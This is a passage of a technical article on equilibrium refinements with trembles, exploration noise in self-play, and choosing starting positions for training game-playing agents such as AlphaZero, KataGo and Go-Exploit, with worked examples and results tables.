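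Banning dominated strategies would not be enough. *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) gives the example of a game in which player 1 can offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 2 should guess that it is not. But if player 1 can also give the money away after a wrong guess, guessing the ace is no longer dominated, because player 1 might pay for a wrong guess only when player 2 guessed the ace.

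To compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a solver requires each sequence of k moves by the same player to have a probability of at least εᵏ. Using the same minimum ε for every sequence can fail badly. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) shows this with a game in which player 1 can either end the game at once and win 2, or play a worse move b. After one reply to b, player 1 chooses between winning 1 and losing 2. Player 1 wants to play b as rarely as possible, but "b, then win 1" and "b, then lose 2" must each have a probability of at least ε. Player 1 therefore plays b with probability 2ε and gives each sequence probability ε. However small ε gets, player 1 chooses to lose 2 half the time after that reply. With a minimum of ε² on the two-move sequences, this error disappears as ε approaches zero.

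### Trembles for the opponent only

Farina and Sandholm go further and assume that only the opponent makes occasional mistakes. In their one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, the machine plays a best response to this opponent, and its own moves have no minimum probability. They proved that every two-player zero-sum game in which players remember their own past moves and observations has such an equilibrium, and that it is always a Nash equilibrium.

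It is also easier to compute. The solver works with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, ε multiplies variables inside the constraints, so the solver has to invert matrices that contain tiny numbers. For a quasi-perfect equilibrium, ε appears in the limits on the right-hand side, and the set of permitted solutions still changes with it. With one-sided trembles, ε affects only the sum to maximise, so the solver can reuse its last solution as a starting point each time ε shrinks. The times for player 1 were:

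| Game | Endpoints | One-sided | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Liar's Dice | 147,420 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Poker endgame | 21,599,932 | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

The endgame comes from the match in which the program Libratus beat top poker professionals, but it is simplified to allow fewer bet sizes. Even the successful refined solutions took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as unrefined ones.

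Farina and Sandholm then played the one-sided strategies against a series of imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of a run of counterfactual regret minimisation. The one-sided strategies usually earned more than Nash equilibria from two commercial solvers. Exceptions, such as in Liar's Dice against the less exploitable opponents, arose because an ordinary solver can happen to find a strategy that punishes a particular mistake well. Farina and Sandholm did not test the strategies against people, and they call the experiment a first smoke test.

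One-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is the natural choice for an agent that executes its moves reliably in a two-player zero-sum game and aims to profit from an opponent's mistakes. It does not guarantee sensible play after the agent's own deviations, so ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium is better if the agent is expected to take over after someone else has made mistakes on its side. Extensive-form perfection makes more sense for an agent that sometimes fails to execute its intended moves, such as a robot whose grip can slip.

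A learned policy may, however, carry out its chosen move every time and still choose badly two moves later, in which case Out could be the better move. Equal trembles are a crude model of such errors, since a learned policy probably errs most where it has practised least. The iterative methods described above all aim at extensive-form perfection, which should matter mainly in close decisions, like the one between In and Out, when the minimum is 0.01 or less.

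One-sided trembles are unsuitable when the players' interests partly overlap. Suppose the machine can either take a payoff of 0 or let player 2 choose between a loss of 1 for both players and a gain of 1 for both. Player 2 can threaten to choose the loss. A machine that never trembles never tests this threat, so there is still an equilibrium in which it takes the 0. Occasional trembles by the machine would give player 2 a reason to choose the gain.

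### Choosing the trembles

The best range of minimum probabilities in Leduc, 0.005 to 0.01, does not carry over to games with many moves. The minimums at one decision must add up to less than 1, so even 0.005 is too high for a game like Go, where a player often has 250 legal moves. Random moves also accumulate in long games. With three actions per decision and a minimum of 0.01, a player moves at random 3% of the time and gets through 100 decisions without a random move in only about 5% of games. Yet a state four separate mistakes away might still come up only once in 100 million games. Ren and colleagues identify this rarity as the main weakness of a small fixed minimum.

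With equal trembles, a disastrous blunder is as likely as a slight inaccuracy. In games with hidden information, this affects what a player infers from a surprising move. If an opponent makes a raise that is slightly wrong with a strong hand and terrible with a weak one, a player who assumes equal trembles gives both explanations the same weight, apart from how often each hand occurs. In a proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, worse mistakes are much less likely than smaller ones. Ganzfried builds such trembles by making each action ε times as likely as the next better one. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009.

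Making worse mistakes less likely gives a more plausible model of a competent opponent, but the worst blunders then become very rare in training, and a beginner might make exactly those. Ganzfried's version also still allows for a player's own mistakes, so it selects Out in the original tree. His earlier *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) considers only mistakes that the other player can see.

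To find the exact limit, an algorithm must also detect when it can stop shrinking ε. The solution of a linear program has a basis, a set of variables that determines all the others. If the same basis remains optimal for every smaller ε, the algorithm can calculate the limit algebraically and stop. Theory provides a value of ε that guarantees this, but it is too small to use in practice. The practical method starts with a larger ε, tests whether the basis is stable, and divides ε by, for example, 1,000 if it is not. According to Farina, this is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than starting from the theoretical value.

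Farina and Sandholm started with a minimum probability of one millionth and used numbers with 1,000 digits after the first attempt, but their solver still failed on the largest game. Rounding can also lose the information the method is meant to provide. In Ganzfried's tree, the probability of In and the probability of In followed by G both go to zero, while the ratio of the second to the first goes to 1. A program that stores only the two limits gets 0 divided by 0 and cannot determine what to play after In, so it has to take the limit of the ratio instead. A trainer who needs only a good approximation can avoid most of these difficulties by using an iterative method with a minimum of about 0.01.

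### How hard refined equilibria are to compute and to check

In two-player zero-sum games, refinement does not make the problem fundamentally harder, because algorithms can find quasi-perfect, extensive-form perfect and proper equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. In November 2026, Ganzfried added the version with cost-dependent trembles at each information set. His result is theoretical and concerns exact solutions, and he leaves an efficient program to future work. The obstacle in large games is the size of the tree, since no program can list every decision point in no-limit hold'em. Trainers can still use trembles in parts of such games, for example inside a search during play or when choosing among stored policies in policy-space response oracles.

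If two players have partly shared interests, even an ordinary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete to compute. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. Quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect equilibria are in the same class. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, proved the same for proper equilibria that rank a player's complete plans by payoff, a question that had been open for almost twenty years. They also found that refinement does make a difference in polytope games, a broader class in which linear constraints describe each player's strategies, because computing a proper equilibrium there is NP-hard even with two players.

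With three or more players, exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so a program can only approximate them. In *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, Etessami (2014) proved that getting close to a perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium is as hard as getting close to a Nash equilibrium. Finding strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating is a different, PPAD-complete task. Such strategies may be far from any equilibrium unless the permitted gain is extremely small. Low regret in a three-player game is therefore weak evidence that a solver has found a refined equilibrium, or even any equilibrium.

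Checking that a proposed solution is trembling-hand perfect can be harder than checking that it is a Nash equilibrium, because a program must establish that a suitable pattern of trembles exists as well as that no player has a better response. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, showed that this check is NP-hard for three players in games given as payoff tables, while for two players a linear program can do it quickly. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists a more precise result by Hansen, who proved that the three-player problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For proper equilibria, checking is already NP-hard with two players, as Zhang and colleagues note. A tester can avoid this difficulty by fixing the size of the trembles in advance and measuring each player's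 regret at every information set, which takes about as long as computing a best response.

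## Exploration noise in self-play

Most reinforcement-learning agents already play some random moves in training to discover better ones. If this noise worked as a tremble, a trainer could cover rare states without a special solver, even in games too large for such a solver. Whether the noise works this way depends on how the agent picks its random moves and what it learns from the games that contain them.

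### Random actions, softmax and entropy bonuses

The simplest method is random-action exploration, also called ε-greedy. With a fixed probability, the exploration rate, the agent picks uniformly among all legal actions. Otherwise it plays the action it currently values most. In the Stop/Continue game, a player 1 that values Stop most and has an exploration rate of 0.1 continues in 5% of games, however much this lowers its payoff.

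Softmax exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature setting. Large mistakes quickly become very rare as the temperature falls. If both players in the Stop/Continue game use softmax, player 1 continues in about seven games in a thousand at a temperature of 1, but in about one in 22,000 at 0.5.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. Entropy (−Σ π(a) log π(a)) is highest when all actions are equally likely. Garrido-Merchán shows that for a single decision, the best policy under this objective is the softmax whose temperature equals the coefficient. The bonus therefore changes the agent's goal as well as its behaviour. In one of his examples, a zero-sum game, both players choose their first action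 40% of the time at equilibrium. With a coefficient of 1, they settle at 49% and 39%, which is the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include the bonus. With a coefficient of 0.05, both end up within half a percentage point of 40%.

### Noise in AlphaZero and KataGo

AlphaZero runs a tree search before every move. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe how each pass of the search moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest score:

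score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the action, and P is the action's prior probability from the neural network. N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number through the action, and c is a constant. The network then trains to predict both the final result of the game and each action's share of the search.

Noise enters in two places. At the root, which is the position where the program has to move, AlphaZero mixes the network's probabilities p with random ones:

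P = (1 − ε)p + εd.

Here ε is the weight of the noise, and d comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. For an empty 19×19 Go board, the distribution's parameter is 0.03, which is small enough that most of the noise falls on roughly a dozen of the 361 points, and on different ones each time. For the first k moves of a game, the program also picks each move at random, with probability equal to that move's share of the search. After that it plays the most-searched move.

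Trudeau and Bowling point out that both kinds of noise slow learning, because the game results reflect a weaker, noisier player and the search shares include the noise. Trainers therefore keep the noise small and sample moves only early in the game, which leaves later positions poorly explored. Trudeau and Bowling address this by starting games from stored positions.

KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero, explores more at the root but keeps most of the noise out of what the network learns about moves. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, had noticed that a good move can look bad until the search goes several moves deeper, and that root noise alone might buy it only a shallow look. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of passes, or playouts, to every root move that the search has tried at all:

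forced playouts = √(2 × P × N).

Suppose the network gives a move a probability close to zero, but the move receives 0.2 from the Dirichlet noise. With KataGo's noise weight of 0.25, the move's prior becomes 0.05. After 1,000 playouts, the search must have sent at least 10 through this move. On average, forcing adds no more than a few percent to the number of playouts.

Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo prunes the target before training on it. From every move except the one with the most playouts, it subtracts playouts, up to the forced number, as long as the move's score stays below the top move's. It then deletes any move left with a single playout. Suppose the top move has a value of 0.2, a prior of 0.6 and 900 playouts, while the noise move has a value of −0.7 and 10 playouts. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, the top move scores 0.22. The noise move would score only 0.17 even with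 a single playout, so KataGo cuts it to one playout and then deletes it. If the noise move had turned out nearly as good as the top move, the search would have given it many playouts without being forced to, and most of those would have stayed in the target.

KataGo can thus explore a move without training the network to play it. Forced playouts help find good moves that the network underrates, but they do little to prepare it for bad ones. The network trains only on positions that occur in the game, so if the search examines a blunder and rejects it, the network doesn't train on the positions that would follow.

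Noise therefore affects both which states the agent visits and what it learns there. Sampling an early move changes the states visited, but it also changes the game result from which the network learns the value of earlier positions. An entropy bonus has both effects too. To improve coverage, a trainer would ideally change only which states the agent visits.

### Testing the claim that exploration is a tremble

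Garrido-Merchán argues that a learner with random-action exploration implicitly targets trembling-hand perfection. His example is a game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

The pair (a, c) is a Nash equilibrium. But if the column player plays d by mistake 1% of the time, a earns 0.99 on average and b earns 1.00, so the row player should switch to b. For the same reason, the column player should prefer c, and only (b, c) remains an equilibrium when both players can make such mistakes. He also argues that softmax exploration resembles properness, because it makes mistakes that lose more payoff rarer. He classifies the link between trembling-hand perfection and robustness to noisy execution as a structural analogy, not a theorem, and it fails in several ways.

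The noise, like a solver's minimum probability, must not shrink too fast, because the learner needs enough time to notice its effects. In 100 games in which the row player tries a, there is a 37% chance that the column player never plays d, and then a and b look equally good. If the column player's noise has already fallen to one in 10,000, that chance rises to 99%.

The players also need to be able to reach an equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain self-play often cycles or behaves chaotically in games with hidden information. Some learners can only represent policies that always choose one action, and in rock-paper-scissors an opponent who learns that action can always win. Adding a little random exploration to such a policy does not make it an equilibrium.

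Softmax has a further problem when a player cannot see whether a mistake has happened. If the example is changed so that the column player always gets 1 from c and 0 from d, it plays d about once in 22,000 games at a temperature of 0.1. Action a is then worse than b by only 1/22,000, so the row player's softmax chooses a almost exactly half the time. Lowering the temperature does not help, because the probability of d shrinks faster than the temperature. Yet the row player must always choose b in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and therefore in a proper one. Random-action exploration would find b, given enough games, because it picks the better action however small the difference.

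*Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* combines a regularisation term with a minimum probability for every action. The regularisation must shrink faster than a sufficiently high power of that minimum, or its pull towards randomness could outweigh a payoff difference that matters only after several mistakes.

### A player's own noise and its opponent's

A learner that meets these requirements may still target a different refinement, depending on whose noise its value estimates include. Suppose player 1 has three opening moves. Safe ends the game with a payoff of 0.9. Precise leads to a second decision by player 1, worth 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Trap lets the opponent reply, and player 1 gets 0.8 if the reply is correct and 2 if it is wrong. During training, both players choose wrongly 10% of the time at these later decisions.

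| Noise included in the values | Safe | Precise | Trap | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.92 | Trap, Safe, Precise |
| Only the opponent's | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Precise, Trap, Safe |
| Neither player's | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Precise, Safe, Trap |

An on-policy learner estimates the value of its actual, noisy behaviour, so if it learns from the results of complete games, its estimates reflect both players' noise. It learns to avoid lines of play that require precision and to set traps that a careful opponent would escape. An off-policy learner estimates the value of a policy other than the one it follows. Ordinary Q-learning, for example, assumes that the agent will choose its best action from its next decision onwards but treats the opponent's moves as part of the environment, so its estimates reflect only the opponent's noise. If a learner assumes best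 play by both sides, random moves affect only which positions it practises.

As the noise shrinks, these three kinds of learning resemble extensive-form perfection, quasi-perfection and subgame perfection respectively. Calling them all trembling-hand perfection hides the fact that the trainer has to choose among them. The choice matters a great deal at high exploration rates, but in this example it stops mattering once the mistake rate drops below 5%, because all three then rank Precise first.

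Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested a learner that assumes best play by both sides. For each position it visits, it looks one move ahead and trains the network towards the value of the best move. A random move changes which position comes next but not the target for the current one. They tried exploration rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 for Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, and chose 0.3. At that rate, a 30-move game contains nine random choices on average, so its result would be a poor estimate of the opening's value under good play.

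They compared this learner with their own version of AlphaZero, which learns values from complete games, and gave both the same amount of training data and the same number of network updates. They used exact solvers to find the true values of 1,500 Connect Four positions and 445 Hex positions. All the positions came from random play, so skilled players would never reach many of them. The off-policy learner's values were more accurate in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 search passes per move, and the gap grew during training. Looking only one move ahead, the off-policy learner lost narrowly to the 512-pass AlphaZero at Connect Four, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and beat it at Hex, with an average score of 0.38.

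This supports using heavy noise with off-policy values, but it does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the off-policy learner also gets a separate target for every position, whereas AlphaZero gets one result per game. The highest rate tried was 0.3, so a higher one might have worked better. In Othello and 9×9 Go, with a rate of 0.15, the learner lost to an AlphaZero-style program that used search, although that program played better when it used the learner's values.

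The method is also limited to games without hidden information. In poker, the value of a position depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how often the opponent makes each move with each hand. Noise changes those frequencies, so a trainer cannot simply leave it out of the values.

### States several mistakes deep

Even noise that never fades seldom reaches states far from normal play. If a state requires three separate mistakes, each with a probability of 1%, it comes up in

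0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

games. A run of ten million games would include it about ten times.

If a game has 40 decisions, each with ten wrong moves that the agent plays with 1% probability apiece, the agent makes four mistakes in an average game. But there are almost ten million ways to choose three decisions and a wrong move at each. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice at playing on after mistakes but almost none after any particular three, so it has to generalise from similar positions.

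Raising the probability of each mistake to 3% makes the state 27 times as common, but triples the number of mistakes in every game. Concentrating the noise in a few games avoids this increase. If a trainer sets the probability to 10% in one game out of ten and to zero in the rest, the average number of mistakes stays at its original level, but the state comes up once in 10,000 games, a hundred times as often. The added mistakes also don't affect the results of the other nine games.

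Lowering the exploration rate during training concentrates visits to states that take several mistakes to reach early in the run. In Rudolph and colleagues' default settings for one method, the rate falls from 0.06 to 0.001. If the decline is linear, half of all visits to a state three mistakes deep happen in the first sixth of training, when the agent is still weak and what it learns about later play is least reliable.

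### Recognising too little or too much noise

| What to check | Too little noise | Too much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Falls towards zero early in training | Stays high even where one move is clearly best |
| Training games | Repeat a few lines of play | Rarely reach positions typical of skilled play |
| Learned values | Differ between runs in rare states | Too low for lines that need precision, too high for traps |
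| Play after a forced deviation | Poor, while self-play scores look stable | Passable, but ordinary play is weak |

Annealing an entropy bonus can make a policy appear to get worse while it improves. In Garrido-Merchán's example, three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, the policy goes from choosing the best action 51% of the time to 99%, but the value including the bonus drops from 1.68 to about 1.00. Trainers should therefore measure payoffs and exploitability without the bonus.

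Training often works best with more noise than the usual settings provide. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, each with millions of information sets, and computed exploitability exactly. For policy gradient methods, which make actions more or less likely according to how well they did, entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability. Popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01, which may help explain why these methods had a poor reputation in such games.

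A similar middle range worked best in other experiments. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, the policy's entropy fell steadily without an entropy bonus. A bonus coefficient of 0.05 gave the best performance, and higher values made it worse. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four of five methods did best with a regularisation coefficient of 0.05 on a small version of Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The fifth did best with 0.1, and lowering its coefficient to 0.02 raised exploitability from 0.086 to 0.232. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) suggests that a middle range works best because an agent with too little noise keeps practising what it knows, while too much noise obscures the learning signal. However, that paper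 did not tune its own coefficient.

Low exploitability does not prove that the noise has covered states after bad moves. With a coefficient of 0.1, an agent at the softmax optimum plays a move worth one point less than the best move only 1/22,000 as often. The noise may help mainly by keeping a mixture of reasonable moves and preventing cycles.

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards all moves equally, including bad ones. To reduce the pull towards bad moves, *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions. This lowered exploitability in most of the games tested, including games with many strictly dominated strategies. But recent versions of a good policy already avoid bad moves, so the agent probably gets less practice at answering them.

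When agents' interests partly overlap, noise can also change which behaviour they settle on. *Decoding trust* (2023) studied two Q-learners in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to the other. Trust emerged less often at higher exploration rates. Adding noise to make cooperation more robust could therefore destroy it.

### Removing actions during self-play

Exploration can only try actions that the training program allows. In Kujur's experiments, actions were removed during both training and testing, so the agents chose their random moves from those that remained. In a chase on a 5×5 grid, the fleeing player's average reward fell from 0.70 to 0.04 when actions were removed at random, and to −0.58 when a learned adversary chose which ones to remove. Always removing the same direction did no harm, because the player found another route. In a five-rank version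 of Leduc hold'em, further training with the actions still missing did not restore performance. A player with fewer options may have no better strategy available, so these losses are not necessarily due to poor learning.

Trainers sometimes remove obviously bad actions to save time. Garrido-Merchán notes that removing strictly dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the other players do, cannot change any agent's optimal policy. But it can also deprive agents of the practice they need in off-path states. In the Stop/Continue game, Continue is strictly dominated. If the trainer removes it, player 1 still learns the right strategy, but player 2 never makes a decision in training.

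## Choosing the positions from which training games start

Random moves during self-play rarely produce several particular mistakes in a row, but a trainer can start games from the state those mistakes would lead to. The agents don't have to play badly to reach it, so each game's result reflects only how they play from there. The games are also shorter, so the same amount of computation produces more results.

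The hard part is deciding which states to start from. In rough order of effort, a trainer can play random opening moves, change the handicap, branch off from past games, start from positions stored in an archive, favour positions that the agent has misjudged, or pick positions by hand.

### Random openings, branches and handicaps

KataGo combines the three options that need the least computation. As Wu describes, a training game on a 19×19 board opens with an average of about 14 moves drawn from the network's move probabilities, without any search. Most of these moves are reasonable. To get stranger openings, KataGo interrupts 5% of games after an average of nine moves, picks between 3 and 10 moves at random, evaluates each once with the network and plays the best. Because there are more than 300 legal moves, the best of such a small sample will often still be poor.

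KataGo also branches off at 2.5% of positions to try an alternative move. It usually draws this move from the network's probabilities, but 5% of the time it picks uniformly from all legal moves. A uniformly random move therefore comes up at about one position in 800, or roughly once in every three games of 250 moves. After each alternative move, a full search looks for the best reply, and the network trains on what it finds. This gives the network practice at answering moves that the program would not make itself, which forced playouts do not provide. But KataGo does not play these branches out, so the network trains on the search's own estimate of the result, and no actual game result corrects that estimate if it is wrong.

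In Go, a trainer can also change the balance of a game by changing the komi, the extra points that White receives for moving second. KataGo draws the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 points and a standard deviation of 1, but 5% of the time it uses a standard deviation of 10. In 5% of games, Black also gets up to three free moves at the start. KataGo adjusts the komi to make 90% of these handicap games even, so about 0.5% of all games start with an uncompensated handicap. A later release, KataGo's *Distributed Training*, draws one komi for setting up the board and another for playing the game, because the developers believed that the old procedure limited the variety of games.

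Wu expected all this to have only a limited effect on learning speed and strength. He wanted KataGo to be useful to amateurs, whose games contain positions that result from bad play by both sides and would never occur in strong self-play.

### Playing on when far behind

Programs in the style of AlphaZero choose moves to maximise their chance of winning. When they are so far behind that every move seems almost certain to lose, their estimates for different moves hardly differ, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, such programs then start to play extremely badly. Training only on even games probably makes this worse. AlphaZero also resigns training games that look lost, so its network gets little practice at playing on from a large deficit. This matters in handicap games, where the stronger player starts behind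 and has to stay close enough to take advantage of the opponent's mistakes.

KataGo plays lost games to the end, though it searches less and records fewer of the positions. It also values points as well as wins. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and on top of that comes

score bonus = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects before the move, b is the width of the board and c is a weight. Suppose KataGo expects to lose by 30 points and can choose between a move that loses by 30 and one that loses by 20. Both are worth −1 as results. With c = 0.5 on a 19×19 board, however, the better move earns a bonus of 0.15 and the other earns nothing.

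Changing the starting position alone would not have been enough. If a player loses from some position whatever it does, every game from there returns −1, so the player cannot learn which moves are better. The trainer has to make the position winnable, for instance by changing the komi, or use a more fine-grained reward than win or loss.

### Restarting from an archive

Go-Exploit, the method that Trudeau and Bowling developed to explore later positions, adds an archive to AlphaZero:

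1. The archive initially contains only the opening position of the game.
2. Before each training game, the program either uses the opening position, typically with a probability of 10%, or draws a position from the archive, with every entry equally likely.
3. It plays on as AlphaZero would, with noise at the root and random choices among the searched moves for the first few turns. These random choices now happen wherever the game starts.
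4. The network trains on the positions from the starting point onwards and on the final result.
5. New positions go into the archive.

Trudeau and Bowling tried two versions of Go-Exploit that get new starting positions from different sources. One stores the states its training games visit. The other runs separate games from the opening position and stores every state the search examines in them, including states the games never reach.

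Search states are more promising for covering positions that follow deviations, because a later game can start from the position after a blunder that the search examined and rejected. But the search concentrates on moves that look plausible, so the position after a move that the network rates very low may never enter the archive. An archive of visited states holds few copies of positions that games rarely reach, so the program rarely draws them.

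Trudeau and Bowling trained each version 30 times and played the resulting programs against 30 copies of AlphaZero, for 1,800 games per comparison. The table shows Go-Exploit's win rates, with draws counting as half a win:

| Contents of the archive | Connect Four, halfway | Connect Four, end | 9×9 Go, a third of the way | 9×9 Go, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visited states | 54% | 64% | 79% | 64% |
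| Recent visited states | 48% | 59% | 80% | 66% |
| Random sample of search states | 51% | 60% | 79% | 67% |
| Recent search states | 58% | 63% | 75% | 65% |

Search states led to faster learning in Connect Four, but the choice made little difference in Go. All four versions visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game. Trudeau and Bowling also tried adding KataGo's random openings and branches to AlphaZero, which improved Connect Four play much less than the four versions did.

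To test the networks' value predictions, Trudeau and Bowling took positions that the search had examined and played each one out without noise. Go-Exploit's squared prediction error was 16–33% lower than AlphaZero's in Connect Four and 27–32% lower in Go. Some of these positions follow rejected moves, so this comes closer than the match results to testing off-path states. However, it compares each network's prediction with the result of the same program's play, so a program that lost from a winning position and correctly predicted the loss would have no error.

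The experiments also do not show how much of the gain came from better coverage. Go-Exploit's games were shorter, so it finished about twice as many per training step, and each one gave the network another independent result to learn from.

### Favouring positions the program misjudged

As a program improves, it handles more and more of the archive well, and uniform sampling wastes more of its games. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, address this by measuring how far the program's estimates were from the result. For position t in a game that ends at position T, they calculate

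R(t) = [1 / (T − t)] × Σ (V(i) − z)², summed over i from t to T.

Here z is the result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and V(i) is the search's value for the move it chose at position i. Suppose a program loses, and its last four estimates were 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and −1. The squared gaps between these estimates and the result of −1 are 3.24, 2.56, 0.25 and 0. The position estimated at 0.8 has an R of 6.05 / 4 = 1.51, while the position estimated at −0.5 has an R of 0.25 / 2 = 0.13.

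Tsai and colleagues call R "regret", but it measures how far the agent's estimate of the outcome is from the actual outcome. Regret, as trainers use it to choose generated levels, compares the agent's return with the best possible return. R can therefore be low in an off-path state where the agent plays badly. In the Stop/Continue game, a player 2 that always takes 1 after Continue and expects to get 1 has predicted its return correctly, though it could have had 5. R can also be high when the agent's judgement is right, because a program that correctly values an even position at 0 is a full point away from either result.

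Most positions have an R near zero, and R falls once the program has practised a position, so a network has trouble predicting it. Tsai and colleagues train a network to rank positions instead. It gives every candidate a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities ρ. The training loss is

loss = −log Σ ρ(s) × exp(R(s)),

which is lowest when the probability is concentrated on the position with the largest R. With three candidates whose R values are 0, 0 and 2, equal probabilities give a loss of −1.14, while a probability of 0.9 on the last one gives −1.91. The ranking network also scores positions that appeared only in the search. Since such positions have no result of their own, a separate output of the network estimates their R.

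The program keeps 100 positions in a buffer. It adds the top-ranked position from each game if there is room or if that position's R is higher than the lowest in the buffer. Half of all training games start from a position in the buffer. The chance of choosing a position is proportional to R¹⁰, so one with a 10% higher R is about 2.6 times as likely to be chosen. After each game from a stored position, the program averages the old R with the new one, so it gradually stops using positions it has mastered.

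Tsai and colleagues trained their program, AlphaZero and the version of Go-Exploit with recent visited states on equal numbers of positions, with two runs per game. Their program finished ahead in all three games, by these margins in Elo points:

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

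A lead of 77 points corresponds to an expected score of about 61%. The added ranking and error outputs made each training step about 25% longer for the small networks in this test, so the lead would be somewhat smaller at equal computing time. For a larger network, the outputs increased training time by only about 3%.

Go-Exploit finished behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex by this measure, but did better than AlphaZero against established outside programs in all three games. It is therefore unclear whether a uniform archive still helps late in training.

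The advantage of choosing positions by error was clearest for a program that was already strong. Tsai and colleagues took an AlphaZero network that won 69.3% of its 9×9 Go games against a KataGo network of similar depth, and trained it further with each method. Its win rate was then 70.2% with AlphaZero, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with the new method, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

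During training from scratch, the average R of stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the buffer to 0.296 when they left. Part of this fall would have happened without any learning, because the buffer selects positions whose first measurement came out high. A case study gives better evidence of learning. In one stored Go position, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which either side would lose its own stones by attacking. White's win rate in that position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. It also rose from 47% to 85% in another position with the same pattern, so the program had apparently learned something about the pattern as well as the stored position. These tests show that the program got stronger, but not necessarily that it copes better with deviations, because none of them forced a mistake on either player.

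### Mixing random openings with restarts

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses both random moves and an archive. Half of the training games begin with zero to eight random legal moves, counting each player's moves separately. The other half restart from archived positions that meet three conditions:

- At least 15 moves remained in the original game.
- The search's value was between −0.8 and 0.8, so neither side was clearly winning.
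- Two or three moves received 85% of the search's attention, so there was a real choice.

The restarted game then continues with a move that was not played in the original game. The program picks the starting position uniformly at random from the stored positions 30% of the time. Otherwise, it picks each position with probability proportional to the square root of how much the search changed the network's estimate.

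Restarts cover reasonable alternatives throughout the game, while random moves include blunders but only in the opening. Neither gives much training on mid-game blunders, which a human opponent might well make.

After two and a half days on eight GPUs, the program reached an estimated 3,251 Elo with 100,000 searches per move. Braun did not test the restarts separately, so their contribution to this result is unknown.

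### Training on one hand-picked problem

The most concentrated example is problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Players often consider it the hardest ever composed. It involves very large fights and shapes that rarely occur in normal games, and programs trained by ordinary self-play missed many of the key moves.

In 2019, Jane Street continued training KataGo's strongest network for a week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the games started from positions in the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games meant to preserve KataGo's general strength. One sixth of the problem games began from the initial position. The rest began from later positions taken from human solutions and from lines that KataGo preferred early in the run. KataGo received only the positions, without the human evaluations of them.

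A collection of variations contains far more late positions than early ones because variations branch. If every position had two continuations, about half of all positions would be at the final move, with nothing left to decide. The developers therefore made later positions less likely to be chosen, so that all move numbers came up about equally often. They also set the komi to whatever KataGo currently estimated to be fair, plus or minus a point or so. Losing a single point could then decide the game, so exact play was necessary.

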